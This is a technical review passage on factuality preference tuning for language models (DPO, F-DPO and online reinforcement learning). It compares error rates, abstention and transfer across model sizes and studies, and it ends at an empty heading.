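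The size of the far model's gain matters more to a developer. Training on far topics alone raised the score by almost 20 points, about four-fifths of the gain from near topics. Most of the benefit on held-out topics therefore didn't depend on how close they were to the training topics, at least within ANAH. This fits a general change in how the model answers such questions better than it fits corrections that spread from each topic to similar ones.

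### Varied instructions in a larger model

Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B on a much broader mix of requests. They started with a version trained to imitate 3,200 human-written answers, and collected 20,000 further instructions generated by Llama-2's chat version. Their model classified each instruction by whether a good answer needed factual knowledge from Wikipedia. A request for a brief history of coffee needs such knowledge, unlike a request for a story about a pig going to the moon.

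For each factual instruction, they had the model write four answers and paired the most accurate with the least accurate. They discarded pairs whose answers differed by more than half a point in helpfulness on a five-point scale, which left 3,315 factuality pairs. They also built 18,454 ordinary pairs ranked by helpfulness.

The table gives true and false claims per answer, with the published error rate in brackets. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to a general set of instructions over those of the model trained only on helpfulness pairs.

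| Training | Biography | AlpacaFact | FAVA | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 21.1 / 26.8 (55.3%) | 16.7 / 29.0 (61.4%) | 21.2 / 25.8 (45.6%) | 27.1% |
| Factuality pairs | 19.8 / 23.9 (52.9%) | 17.5 / 19.0 (51.8%) | 20.0 / 15.9 (42.1%) | 40.8% |
| Helpfulness pairs | 24.6 / 35.0 (57.7%) | 22.9 / 34.6 (58.4%) | 28.1 / 26.8 (47.1%) | 50.0% |
| Both kinds of pair | 23.7 / 30.3 (55.1%) | 23.1 / 28.7 (55.0%) | 27.1 / 23.3 (43.6%) | 51.7% |
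| Both, after a changed imitation step | 25.9 / 28.5 (52.1%) | 24.1 / 25.5 (51.3%) | 29.0 / 22.2 (41.1%) | 51.2% |

Training on factuality pairs cut false claims by 34% on AlpacaFact and 38% on FAVA compared with imitation alone, while the number of true claims changed by about one per answer. The published error rates fell by 16% and 8% in relative terms. Gains were smaller on biographies, where false claims fell by 11% and the error rate by 4%. *Beyond Under-Alignment* found the reverse pattern, with training on biographies helping biographies most.

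Neither AlpacaFact nor FAVA is a strict out-of-domain test for this model. Lin and colleagues picked the AlpacaFact prompts by asking the same question about Wikipedia that they used to pick training instructions. One of FAVA's sources, Open Assistant, also supplied the human-written answers for the imitation step. Biographies are probably the least typical of the training mix, and they improved least.

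The factuality-only model's answers also became about a fifth longer on AlpacaFact and FAVA, even though the number of checkable claims fell by a similar proportion. The extra text could be useful explanation or vague filler, and claim counts cannot distinguish the two.

Training on factuality pairs alone improved instruction following, but by less than ordinary pairs would have. GPT-4 preferred the factuality-only model's answers to the helpfulness-trained model's in 40.8% of cases, compared with 27.1% for the model trained by imitation alone. Lin and colleagues describe factuality-only training as coming at the expense of instruction following, which is true only in comparison with helpfulness training.

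Using both kinds of pair removed the loss. Compared with helpfulness pairs alone, it reduced the error rate by 5% on biographies, 6% on AlpacaFact and 7% on FAVA. In the last version, the model also trained on its own earlier answers to factual instructions instead of human answers, which might contain facts it hadn't learned. The reductions then grew to 10%, 12% and 13%, with slightly more true claims on all three tests.

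### Does variety of prompts explain the differences?

*Beyond Under-Alignment* seems to disagree with Gu and colleagues about whether more data helps. *Beyond Under-Alignment* found that adding biography pairs soon stopped helping Llama-2, on both biographies and FAVA, while Gu and colleagues found steady gains up to the full training set. Lin and colleagues increased their factuality pairs from 3,315 to 5,126 by pairing more of the answers they already had, and the score on biographies went from 44.9% to 45.0%.

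| What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|
| More pairs from the same instructions (Lin and colleagues) | No clear gain on biographies |
| More pairs from biographies (*Beyond Under-Alignment*) | Early peak on biographies and FAVA |
| More questions about the same topics (Gu and colleagues) | 8.5 points on held-out ANAH topics |
| More topics (Gu and colleagues) | 12.5 points on held-out ANAH topics |

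Variety in the training prompts could explain all four results. Another pair from the same prompt adds little new, and another celebrity biography calls for much the same writing. A new question or topic trains the model to favor accurate statements in a different setting.

In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, training on pairs whose answers differed by 10 to 20 points in accuracy worked better out of domain than training on pairs with a wider gap. The researchers suggest this is because the labels reflect an outside source, which may not match the model's own knowledge. *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (2024) similarly reports that repeated revision kept making the preferred training answers more accurate, but test results stopped improving after the third round.

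There are other explanations, however. Llama-2 already scored 82% on biographies before tuning, whereas Gu and colleagues' model scored 49% on ANAH and had far more room to improve. The same grader ranked the training pairs and scored the model on ANAH, so part of the steady rise could reflect better adaptation to that grader. Most importantly, they ran the experiments with more topics only on ANAH and did not test whether the extra topics also improved biographies, so the evidence that variety helps on a new kind of prompt is indirect.

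Huang and Chen offer some indirect evidence. When they trained Gemma-2B on factuality data without the ordinary preference data, its precision fell to 65.7%, below the 77.4% from imitation alone. The model overfitted and often repeated itself. A broad mix of data seems to protect against this, although the ordinary data differed from the factuality data in what it rewarded as well as in its prompts.

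Later studies mostly assume that varied prompts help. *Only Say What You Know* calls natural and diverse prompts crucial and selects 8,000 from ELI5, a large collection of Reddit users' questions. Chen and colleagues first tried to pick factual questions out of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, but the language model they used as a filter let through many poor prompts. They instead had Llama 4 write 7,000 new prompts, using real conversations as examples of what people ask and LongFact questions as examples of what requires facts to answer.

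The 41% reduction from Chen and colleagues' length-matched DPO is the best result for DPO on a broad range of prompts. One of the six test sets, LongFact, is close to the training prompts by design, while the other five are less similar to them. Chen and colleagues did not train a matching model on a narrow set of prompts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the variety of prompts.

Li and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that varied training questions aren't enough. Their 7,993 questions also came from ELI5, yet DPO on answer pairs ranked by FActScore barely improved precision. DPO did better only when they ranked answers to the same questions by their checklist and truthfulness rewards.

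A direct test would be to train three versions of the same model on the same number of preference pairs, drawn from one, five or twenty kinds of request, and have an independent grader score their answers to a kind of request none of them had seen. The test would also need to count true claims, because Mask-DPO's gain on biographies came with a large loss of detail.

Specialised subjects would need their own tests. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* acknowledges that its definition of a hallucination does not explicitly account for accuracy in fields such as law and medicine. Tian and colleagues found small gains when transferring between biographies and medical questions.

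## Whether gains reach short questions and false premises

The easiest way for a model to lower its error rate in a long answer is to leave out facts it is unsure of, such as Yo-Yo Ma's birth year in a biography of him. If a user instead asks a short question about when he was born, the model can only be right, be wrong or abstain.

Studies of short questions therefore need to report both accuracy, which is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the share that it answers wrongly. The model abstains on the rest, so wrong answers can become rarer without any gain in accuracy.

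### The same fact in a long and a short answer

Even without tuning, a model's long and short answers often disagree. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, prepared five short questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics, half of them popular and half obscure. They asked 16 models each question separately, and also combined the five questions on each topic into a single long request.

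For almost every model, the short and long answers were both right or both wrong on 73–78% of the facts. (Two unrelated sets of answers, each right 40% of the time, would match on 52%.) In most mismatches, the short answer was right and the long one was wrong. Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth.

Some errors in long answers concern facts that the model can supply when asked directly. If tuning gets the model to use those facts in long answers, the long answers improve and the short ones stay the same, because they were already right. Small gains on short questions are therefore consistent with the model using its existing knowledge better, but losses are harder to explain that way.

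### Short questions after training on biographies

*Beyond Under-Alignment* reports losses on two sets of short questions for chatbots trained only on biographies. One set has 946 questions about entities, such as which languages Mila Kunis spoke as a child. The other has 986 questions with false premises, such as why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, when he actually won the 1921 prize. A good answer to a question in the second set corrects the premise.

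The table gives accuracy in percent. The averages cover DPO and the four related algorithms.

| Training | Llama-2, entities | Llama-2, false premises | Llama-3, entities | Llama-3, false premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.09 | 22.99 | 74.29 | 82.91 |
| **DPO** | | | | |
| Biography pairs | 65.11 | 36.18 | 70.21 | 56.01 |
| With single-fact pairs | 69.56 | 39.03 | 77.27 | 67.30 |
| With TriviaQA pairs | 71.62 | 29.22 | 77.90 | 50.21 |
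| **Average of five algorithms** | | | | |
| Biography pairs | 64.64 | 37.49 | 67.67 | 62.98 |
| With single-fact pairs | 68.21 | 35.93 | 76.56 | 84.74 |
| With TriviaQA pairs | 71.79 | 23.04 | 80.22 | 54.83 |

After DPO on biography pairs, accuracy on entity questions fell by 4 points for Llama-3 and 3 points for Llama-2. Chance alone could move each score by a point or two, so neither drop is strong evidence by itself. But the tuning probably did lower accuracy, because accuracy fell with all five algorithms on both models, and Llama-2's fell further as the researchers added more biography pairs.

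The effects on false premises are larger, and they differ in direction between the two models. Llama-3's accuracy fell by 27 points with DPO and by 36 with RSO, to 47.26%, while Llama-2's rose with every algorithm. The 8.47% that the paper's text gives as the maximum drop is the fall in Llama-3's average over all four tests with RSO, from 78.18 to 69.71. That average includes gains on biographies and FAVA, which partly offset the loss on false premises.

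The paper doesn't explain why the two models differ. One possible reason is that training never rewards a model for challenging the request, because every training prompt asks for the life of a real person. Llama-3 corrected most false premises before tuning, so its performance had more room to fall than that of Llama-2, which caught fewer than a quarter. This doesn't explain why Llama-2 improved.

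Llama-3's fall of 27 points, on a task absent from training, looks more like over-alignment than the under-alignment that the researchers diagnosed.

### What pairs about single facts add

The single-fact pairs train a model to judge whether a statement is true. The researchers also tried adding pairs based on questions about the same famous people, taken from the large trivia collection TriviaQA.

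The single-fact pairs gave higher accuracy on entity questions than biography pairs alone in nine of ten runs. On average, they brought Llama-2 back to its starting accuracy on these questions and Llama-3 slightly above its own. They also restored Llama-3's average accuracy on questions with false premises, although its accuracy with DPO stayed well below the starting level.

Training on TriviaQA pairs improved answers to entity questions more but lowered accuracy on false premises in all ten runs. The false-premise losses averaged 14 points for Llama-2 and 8 for Llama-3, although the researchers describe the losses outside entity questions as slight.

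Each kind of preference pair helped most with the questions it resembles. Judging statements gives a model practice at spotting false ones, and trivia questions give it practice at supplying an answer. One would expect this if tuning mainly teaches habits tied to particular kinds of prompt.

A model could score 100% on false premises by objecting to every question, so that score means little without its score on entity questions. Llama-3, tuned with KTO and single-fact pairs, scored 96.80% on false premises and answered 77.35% of entity questions correctly, so it had not simply learned to object to every question.

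### TruthfulQA and the trouble with word overlap

TruthfulQA, another common test, consists of questions that invite a popular misconception, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. Lin and colleagues tested their 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models on it and scored the answers with BLEU and ROUGE, two measures based on the words an answer shares with reference answers. Higher scores are better.

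| Model | BLEU | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Factuality pairs | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| Helpfulness pairs | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Both kinds of pair | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Both, after a changed imitation step | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.21 | 1.16 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that training on factuality pairs makes answers more truthful. Models trained on these pairs scored higher on both BLEU and ROUGE than models trained on helpfulness pairs. But compared with models trained by imitation alone, they scored lower on BLEU and higher on ROUGE. The researchers attribute such conflicts to length, since models trained by DPO wrote longer answers.

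Word overlap is a poor test of truth because contradictory sentences can share most of their words, as "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" and "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" do. Llama-2-Chat also has the highest ROUGE score in the table, although it had the highest error rate of these models on biographies. The TruthfulQA results are therefore weak evidence about whether factuality tuning helps. Multiple-choice scoring doesn't depend on word overlap, and *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* reports gains on that version.

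### One reward for both lengths

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, looked for a single reward that would work for both long and short answers. They trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with online reinforcement learning. The training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and GPT-4.1 selected the ones that called for facts.

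For each prompt, the researchers stored up to ten relevant web pages. During training, software retrieved the passages most relevant to each new answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, looked for contradictions. The reward was

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the passages contradict nothing in the answer,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A claim that the passages neither confirm nor contradict costs nothing. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the full reward.

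The long-form tests were Biography and WildHallucination, a set of questions about real-world entities. PopQA contains short questions about famous and obscure subjects, and GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. In the main tests, the short-question prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. A second version of the prompts required a guess. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B in percent.

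| Training | Long-form error rate | PopQA wrong | GPQA wrong | PopQA right, forced to guess | GPQA right, forced to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 20.2 | 48.2 |
| Imitation of its most accurate answers | 60.9 | 70.4 | 50.0 | 20.4 | 47.9 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 18.6 | 47.5 |
| Online, VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 19.6 | 47.7 |
| Online, binary reward | 37.5 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 20.6 | 48.8 |

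In its 2025 abstract, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports a 39.3% reduction in long-form errors, with 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers on PopQA and GPQA. These percentages are not comparable because the first is a relative reduction, from 61.9% to 37.5%, while the other two are drops in percentage points, equivalent to relative reductions of 62% and 43%. The later conference version instead gives a relative reduction of 54.4% for PopQA and GPQA together.

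The paper also gives two baseline error rates for long answers. The 76.2% in its introduction is for Biography alone, and the 61.9% in its results section is the average of the two long-form tests. Errors on Biography fell to 45.8%, a relative reduction of 40%, so the choice of baseline barely affects the headline result.

### How much of the gain is abstention

The published rates allow a full breakdown of Qwen3-8B's short answers before and after training with the binary reward.

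| Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

On these figures, the whole reduction in wrong answers came from abstention, and right answers became slightly rarer. But the model was selective about when to abstain. Its accuracy fell by 2.4 points on PopQA and 4.6 on GPQA, compared with the drops of about 10 and 13 points expected if it had abstained at random.

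When the model had to guess, its accuracy was almost the same as before training. It had therefore kept its knowledge but hadn't become better at recalling facts for short questions. This fits the view that training teaches a model to hold back when it knows little about a topic.

The model was similarly selective in its long answers. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On general instructions, the model's win rate against a reference model fell slightly, from 54.7% before training to 53.9%. After training with the VeriScore reward instead, it was only 42.2%.

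The DPO row is the most direct evidence on factuality preference tuning itself. Chen, Asai and colleagues ranked eight answers to each prompt by the share of correct claims, then formed preference pairs from answers matched in length. Long-form errors fell by 14%, but wrong short answers fell by only 6% on average. For Qwen3-4B, long-form errors fell by 11% and wrong short answers by less than 1%.

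When Qwen3-8B had to guess, its accuracy was slightly lower after DPO, so the small drop in wrong answers probably reflects more abstention as well. In this study, DPO's gains did not carry over to short questions even when the prompts covered more than biographies.

Fixed pairs may be a poor way to teach abstention. A pair can favour "I don't know" only if the model wrote it in one of its eight answers and the grader preferred it. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before training. Online training, by contrast, can reinforce a rare response each time it appears.

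### When abstaining pays

The reward for abstaining determines how cautious a model should become. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns $a$. A model that is right with probability $p$ does better on average by abstaining whenever $p < a$.

When only correctness is rewarded, $a$ is zero and a guess never scores lower than abstaining. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards*, such rewards often make wrong answers more common in other subject areas. Wang and colleagues set $a$ at 0.1 for short questions, so abstaining has a higher expected reward than guessing only when the model has less than a 10% chance of being right.

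In the study by Chen, Asai and colleagues, $a$ is 1. Abstaining is then never worse than answering, and a model that cared only about the reward could decline everything. A second term in the training objective prevents this by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour. For a given prompt, the ideal result of the two terms together is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

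where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the untrained model and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Every error-free answer has the same reward, so training multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their proportions unchanged.

For example, suppose the untrained model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, answers wrongly 75% of the time and abstains 5% of the time. If training eliminated the wrong answers, the model would be right 80% of the time and abstain 20%. That ideal applies to training prompts, where a verifier can identify the wrong answers. On a new question, the model can rely only on its own uncertainty, which may be why accuracy on PopQA didn't rise.

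In one experiment, when the penalty's weight $\beta$ was 0.001, the model earned its reward by writing very short, uninformative answers. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. The penalty may also help explain why this all-or-nothing reward preserved true claims in biographies when a similar one used by Wang and colleagues usually did not. They trained without such a penalty, and they required support for every claim, not just the absence of a contradiction.

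Other researchers disagree about how much accuracy a model must lose in order to abstain. *KARL* (2026) argues that fixed rewards for abstaining make models too cautious, because the rewards don't depend on what the model knows. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a three-billion-parameter model became better at declining unanswerable questions while still doing well on answerable ones.

### From short questions to long answers

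Caution may also carry over in the other direction. Wang and colleagues trained their models on requests for long answers and on short trivia and mathematics questions. A quarter of the mathematics questions were deliberately unanswerable. For the versions whose reasoning summaries the grader checked, the table shows the effect on two sets of short questions, including SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions.

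| Model | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 33.7% | 65.9% | 2.7% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 45.4% | 28.9% | 1.8% | 13.0% |
| MiMo-7B, before | 36.5% | 61.5% | 1.9% | 51.1% |
| MiMo-7B, after | 45.9% | 27.9% | 2.2% | 14.2% |

Wrong answers became much rarer on both TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The share of right answers rose by about 10 points on TriviaQA, whose training questions the researchers had used, but barely changed on SimpleQA. The caution therefore carried over to an unfamiliar set of questions, but most of the gain in accuracy did not. MiMo also learned caution faster. Its share of wrong answers on TriviaQA dropped sharply within the first 40 training steps, while most of its gain in accuracy came later.

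The researchers think the short questions taught the trained models to refuse to write some biographies. That is plausible but unproven, because the models also trained on long answers, and that training may also have rewarded refusals. If the grader counted a refusal as an answer without errors, as the researchers did in their tests, a refusal would have scored about 0.8 out of 1 even after the penalty for giving little information. Training one model only on short questions would separate the two causes.

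Refusals can also come from long-form training alone. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) removed doubtful claims from a model's own answers and trained it to imitate what was left, or to refuse if nothing was. On biographies, the share of supported claims from Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 29.6% to 76.6%. But the model also declined 29.3% of requests, up from 1.2%, and its other answers shrank from 63 claims to about 11. Removing claims at random produced a similar refusal rate and about half the gain in accuracy, so much of the improvement didn't depend on identifying false claims.

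Learned caution can depend heavily on the wording of a prompt. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues instructed the model in only half of the training prompts to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Chen, Asai and colleagues included a similar instruction in their main tests of short questions, so a chatbot without one may show a smaller reduction in wrong answers than they found.

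## Whether the gains hold across model sizes

Tian and colleagues report results for only one model size, seven billion parameters. Testing properly whether the gains hold at other sizes would require applying one recipe to several sizes of the same model family and scoring every version with the same grader on the same prompts. If the family or the grader also changes, that change could explain a difference in the gains. Several studies come close to this design, but they cover a narrow range of sizes, use online reinforcement learning or measure a different kind of error.

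### Seven models trained on the same pairs

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* covers the most models, seven existing chatbots with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Its method, F-DPO, is related to factuality preference tuning but doesn't train each model on its own answers. All seven were trained on the same 45,000 pairs, built from Skywork, a general preference dataset.

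GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each answer as factual or hallucinated. The researchers also had a language model insert errors into correct answers to create more hallucinated ones. If the preferred answer in a pair was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual, they swapped the two.

F-DPO then adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \lambda d\,]\big)\Big]$$

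Here $d$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ was 100 in the main tests. With $\lambda$ that high, a pair that differs in factuality keeps almost its full influence on training until the gap between the two changes in log-probability nears 100, whereas in ordinary DPO its influence would fade at a much smaller gap.

GPT-4o-mini scored answers to held-out Skywork prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5.

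| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO | Relative change, before to F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | −55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | −80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | −89% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | −31% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | −40% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | +18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | −6% |

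F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on all seven models, but it left Gemma-2-2B worse than the original model. The paper nevertheless describes the gains as consistent over both the original models and ordinary DPO. Every published rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests 500 test answers. If so, Gemma-2-2B gave nine more hallucinated answers than before and Gemma-2-9B gave two fewer, and chance could explain either change.

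The researchers also conclude that larger models gain more, and within each family the larger models had larger relative reductions. However, only the two Gemma models belong to the same generation, and their results are the least certain. Family also predicts the reduction better than size does. Every Qwen model gained more than either Llama model, and the one-billion-parameter Llama model gained more than the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model.

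The models' starting error rates don't explain the pattern either. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B both started at 7.2%, but one fell to 0.8% and the other only to 6.8%.

### What this hallucination rate measures

The hallucination rate is the share of answers judged bad, whereas the error rate used in most of this literature is the share of claims that are false. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, 5 of them false, and the judge gives it a 6, for "generally factual". That answer already counts as free of hallucination, so cutting the false claims to one would lower the error rate from 25% to 5% without changing the hallucination rate. An 80% fall in one measure is therefore not comparable with a 58% fall in the other. The study also doesn't report claim counts, so it is unclear how far the models corrected errors and how far they left claims out.

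GPT-4o-mini's factuality scores depend on more than factual accuracy. In one example, a user asked for help breaking an agency's encryption. The model trained with ordinary DPO went along with the request, and GPT-4o-mini gave its answer a factuality score of 1 because it promoted illegal acts. The F-DPO model largely refused and scored 9. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from refusing harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini also labelled the training pairs, although its scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample of answers (0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement).

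The best-known result, Qwen3-8B's fall from 42.4% to 8.4%, needs careful interpretation. The starting rate is more than twice that of Qwen2-7B, an older and slightly smaller model. GPT-4o-mini also rated 49% of Qwen3-8B's answers as inadequately helpful before F-DPO and 12% after, so training seems to have fixed a broader problem than false claims.

On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, the same judge found hallucinations in 1.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers before F-DPO and 3.0% after. Four of the seven models improved on that test and three got worse, none by more than about two percentage points. The large reductions therefore appeared only on prompts from the same collection as the training data.

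### Comparisons within one family

Li and colleagues come closest to a proper test of whether the gains hold across model sizes when models recall facts from memory. They applied their checklist and truthfulness rewards to pretrained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and tested them all on the same four test sets. Before training, each model saw ten example answers in its prompt to show it what to write. The table gives error rates before and after training, calculated from the published scores, with the relative reduction in brackets.

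| Test set | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 63.4% → 45.0% (29%) | 53.2% → 38.8% (27%) | 60.0% → 40.7% (32%) |
| LongWiki | 64.1% → 51.3% (20%) | 56.5% → 44.8% (21%) | 54.7% → 46.8% (14%) |
| LongFact | 40.0% → 32.5% (19%) | 31.5% → 29.6% (6%) | 30.9% → 25.3% (18%) |
| Factory | 73.3% → 69.9% (5%) | 69.8% → 65.0% (7%) | 68.2% → 56.6% (17%) |

Errors fell in all 12 comparisons, but the reductions didn't grow or shrink steadily with model size. The largest model improved most on two test sets and least on another. These models were trained with online reinforcement learning. They started as text predictors, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer questions at all, and a chatbot of the same size might gain less.

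Chen, Asai and colleagues compared two sizes of an existing chatbot, Qwen3. Their all-or-nothing reward cut long-form errors by 43.0% in the 4B model and 39.3% in the 8B model. The two ended at almost the same error rate, 37.7% and 37.5%, although the smaller one had started higher. In the same study, DPO cut errors by 14% in the larger model and 11% in the smaller, and the VeriScore reward cut them by 34% and 29%. These differences are small and point in opposite directions, which suggests that doubling the size mattered little. Besides size, the all-or-nothing runs differed in the penalty for drifting from the original model, which was three times as large for the 4B version.

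*Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tests DPO across the widest range of model sizes, but on a different kind of error. Models had to extract details, such as pressure limits, from long regulatory documents. Each preferred answer was correct, and the rejected answer was a copy with one detail changed, such as 75 megapascals instead of 70. The error rate is the share of details that didn't match the experts' annotations.

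| Qwen2.5 model | Before | After | Fall in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 28% | 11% | 17 | 61% |
| 14B | 22% | 8% | 14 | 64% |
| 72B | 14% | 6% | 8 | 57% |

The fall in percentage points was half as large for the largest model as for the smallest, but the relative reduction was almost the same. The slightly smaller relative reduction at 72B could be noise, since a final rate one point higher or lower would make it 50% or 64%. But the task required careful reading, because every correct answer was in the documents, whereas writing a biography from memory depends on what the model has learned. The 72B model could also take in four times as much text at once as the other two, which may have helped it on the longest inputs.

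*InFact* (2025) reports results for two small models, Llama-3.2 at one and three billion parameters. At both sizes, its DPO-trained models had the best precision of the methods it compared, with minor losses of recall.

### Evidence from 70 billion parameters upwards

Comparing results across studies, or even across experiments, can be misleading. Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2 at two sizes on biographies of the same 183 people. In a pilot with the 7B model, tuning on factuality pairs lowered the error rate by 6%, from 62.1% to 58.4%. In the 70B model, it lowered the error rate by 4%.

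However, the 7B model trained only on biographies and first learned to imitate ones it had written itself, while the 70B model trained on varied instructions and first learned to imitate human-written answers. Either difference could easily hide an effect of size. Results also vary widely at a single size. In the conference version of their paper, Tian and colleagues cut errors in Llama-2 7B's biographies by 62%, about ten times the reduction in the pilot.

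*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on models with up to 405 billion parameters, describes a different approach to factuality. Meta's researchers probed what the model knew and trained it to refuse questions beyond its knowledge. A gain from that training would show the effect of teaching a model to refuse, not the effect of ranking long answers by their share of false claims.

The report does contain evidence on size for a related problem, teaching a model to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety examples than the 70B model to reach comparable safety, and Meta used different mixtures for different sizes, including in DPO training. If factuality training behaves similarly, a recipe developed on one size may work less well on another, and testing every size with that recipe could understate the gains at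 the other sizes. Researchers would also need to compare each size at its own best settings.

The error rate that a company publishes for a finished model, for example in a system card (the safety and performance report released with it), can't by itself show how much factuality training helped. Newer models also differ from older ones in their data, size and ability to reason. Isolating the effect would take a second version of the same model, trained identically except for the factuality step. For facts recalled from memory, the largest model in the controlled results described here has 70 billion parameters, and the comparisons between sizes stop at 32 billion. How much the largest current models would gain is still unknown.

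### Why size could matter in either direction

The simplest reason to expect smaller gains in larger models is that they make fewer errors to begin with. That makes the drop in percentage points smaller, as in Liu and colleagues' results, but it doesn't make the relative reduction smaller.

The relative reduction changes only if larger models make a different mix of errors. Tuning could correct false claims about facts the model has learned but fails to recall, while the model can only omit false claims about facts it never learned. In the made-up example below, each model makes 100 claims. The last two rows show the error rate after each kind of change, with the relative reduction in brackets.

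| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about facts it has learned | 10 | 12 |
| False claims about facts it hasn't learned | 30 | 8 |
| Error rate before tuning | 40% | 20% |
| After correcting half of the first kind | 35% (13%) | 14% (30%) |
| After omitting half of the second kind | 29% (26%) | 17% (17%) |

The large model benefits more from correcting claims, and the small one from omitting them. If tuning leads models to do both, the relative reduction in errors could be about the same at every size, as in several of the comparisons above. A similar reduction across sizes is therefore compatible with both better recall and more caution about what to claim.

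There is some evidence that larger models have more to gain from better recall. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, even GPT-5 and Gemini 3 often had to reason first to recall facts they had encoded. In Li and colleagues' study, the recall score rose most for the 32B model on all three test sets where it was measured, so the model's lower error rate didn't come from leaving out true claims. But models that reason before answering may already have much of this gain, leaving less for factuality tuning to add.

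Errors also don't disappear quickly as models grow. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that the larger of their 16 models were only modestly better at recalling facts. In Lin and colleagues' tests, biographies by the 70B version of Llama-2-Chat averaged 43.6 unsupported claims each, about two-thirds of all their claims, so there were still many errors to remove at that size.

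## Whether independent studies and other graders confirm the reductions

Other researchers could confirm Tian and colleagues' reductions through an exact replication, which repeats the study with the same models, data and code. They could also do a re-run, which applies the recipe to models and prompts they choose themselves, often as a baseline for a new method.

No exact replication of the 2023 study appears to exist. Several teams have repeated its method, but they compare a model with its own earlier version, whereas the study's 58% and 40% figures come from comparing Llama-2-Chat with a separately tuned Llama-2. The original study is therefore the only evidence for those figures.

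### A retrained 70-billion-parameter model

The closest thing to a replication covers a later study, in which Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2 70B models on varied instructions. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reported retraining four of those models on data they had rebuilt from published sources.

Two of the models had ordinary training, which includes DPO on helpfulness pairs. The other two had factuality training, which changes the imitation step and adds factuality pairs to DPO.

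The full factuality version had a 10% lower error rate on biographies than ordinary training in the original study, but only a 5% lower rate in the retraining (45.8% versus 48.4%).

About half of the advantage therefore remained, but DPO didn't lower the factuality model's error rate, which was 45.4% before that step and 45.8% after. Ordinary DPO raised the rate more, from 46.1% to 48.4%. The factuality pairs may have offset most of the harm from the helpfulness pairs without producing a net reduction in errors.

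Lin and colleagues had not released the two reward models that ranked their pairs, so Amatya and colleagues retrained with substitutes. They also trained each model only once and scored the answers with a newer judge. They say they cannot isolate the cause of the difference.

### Re-runs of the original recipe

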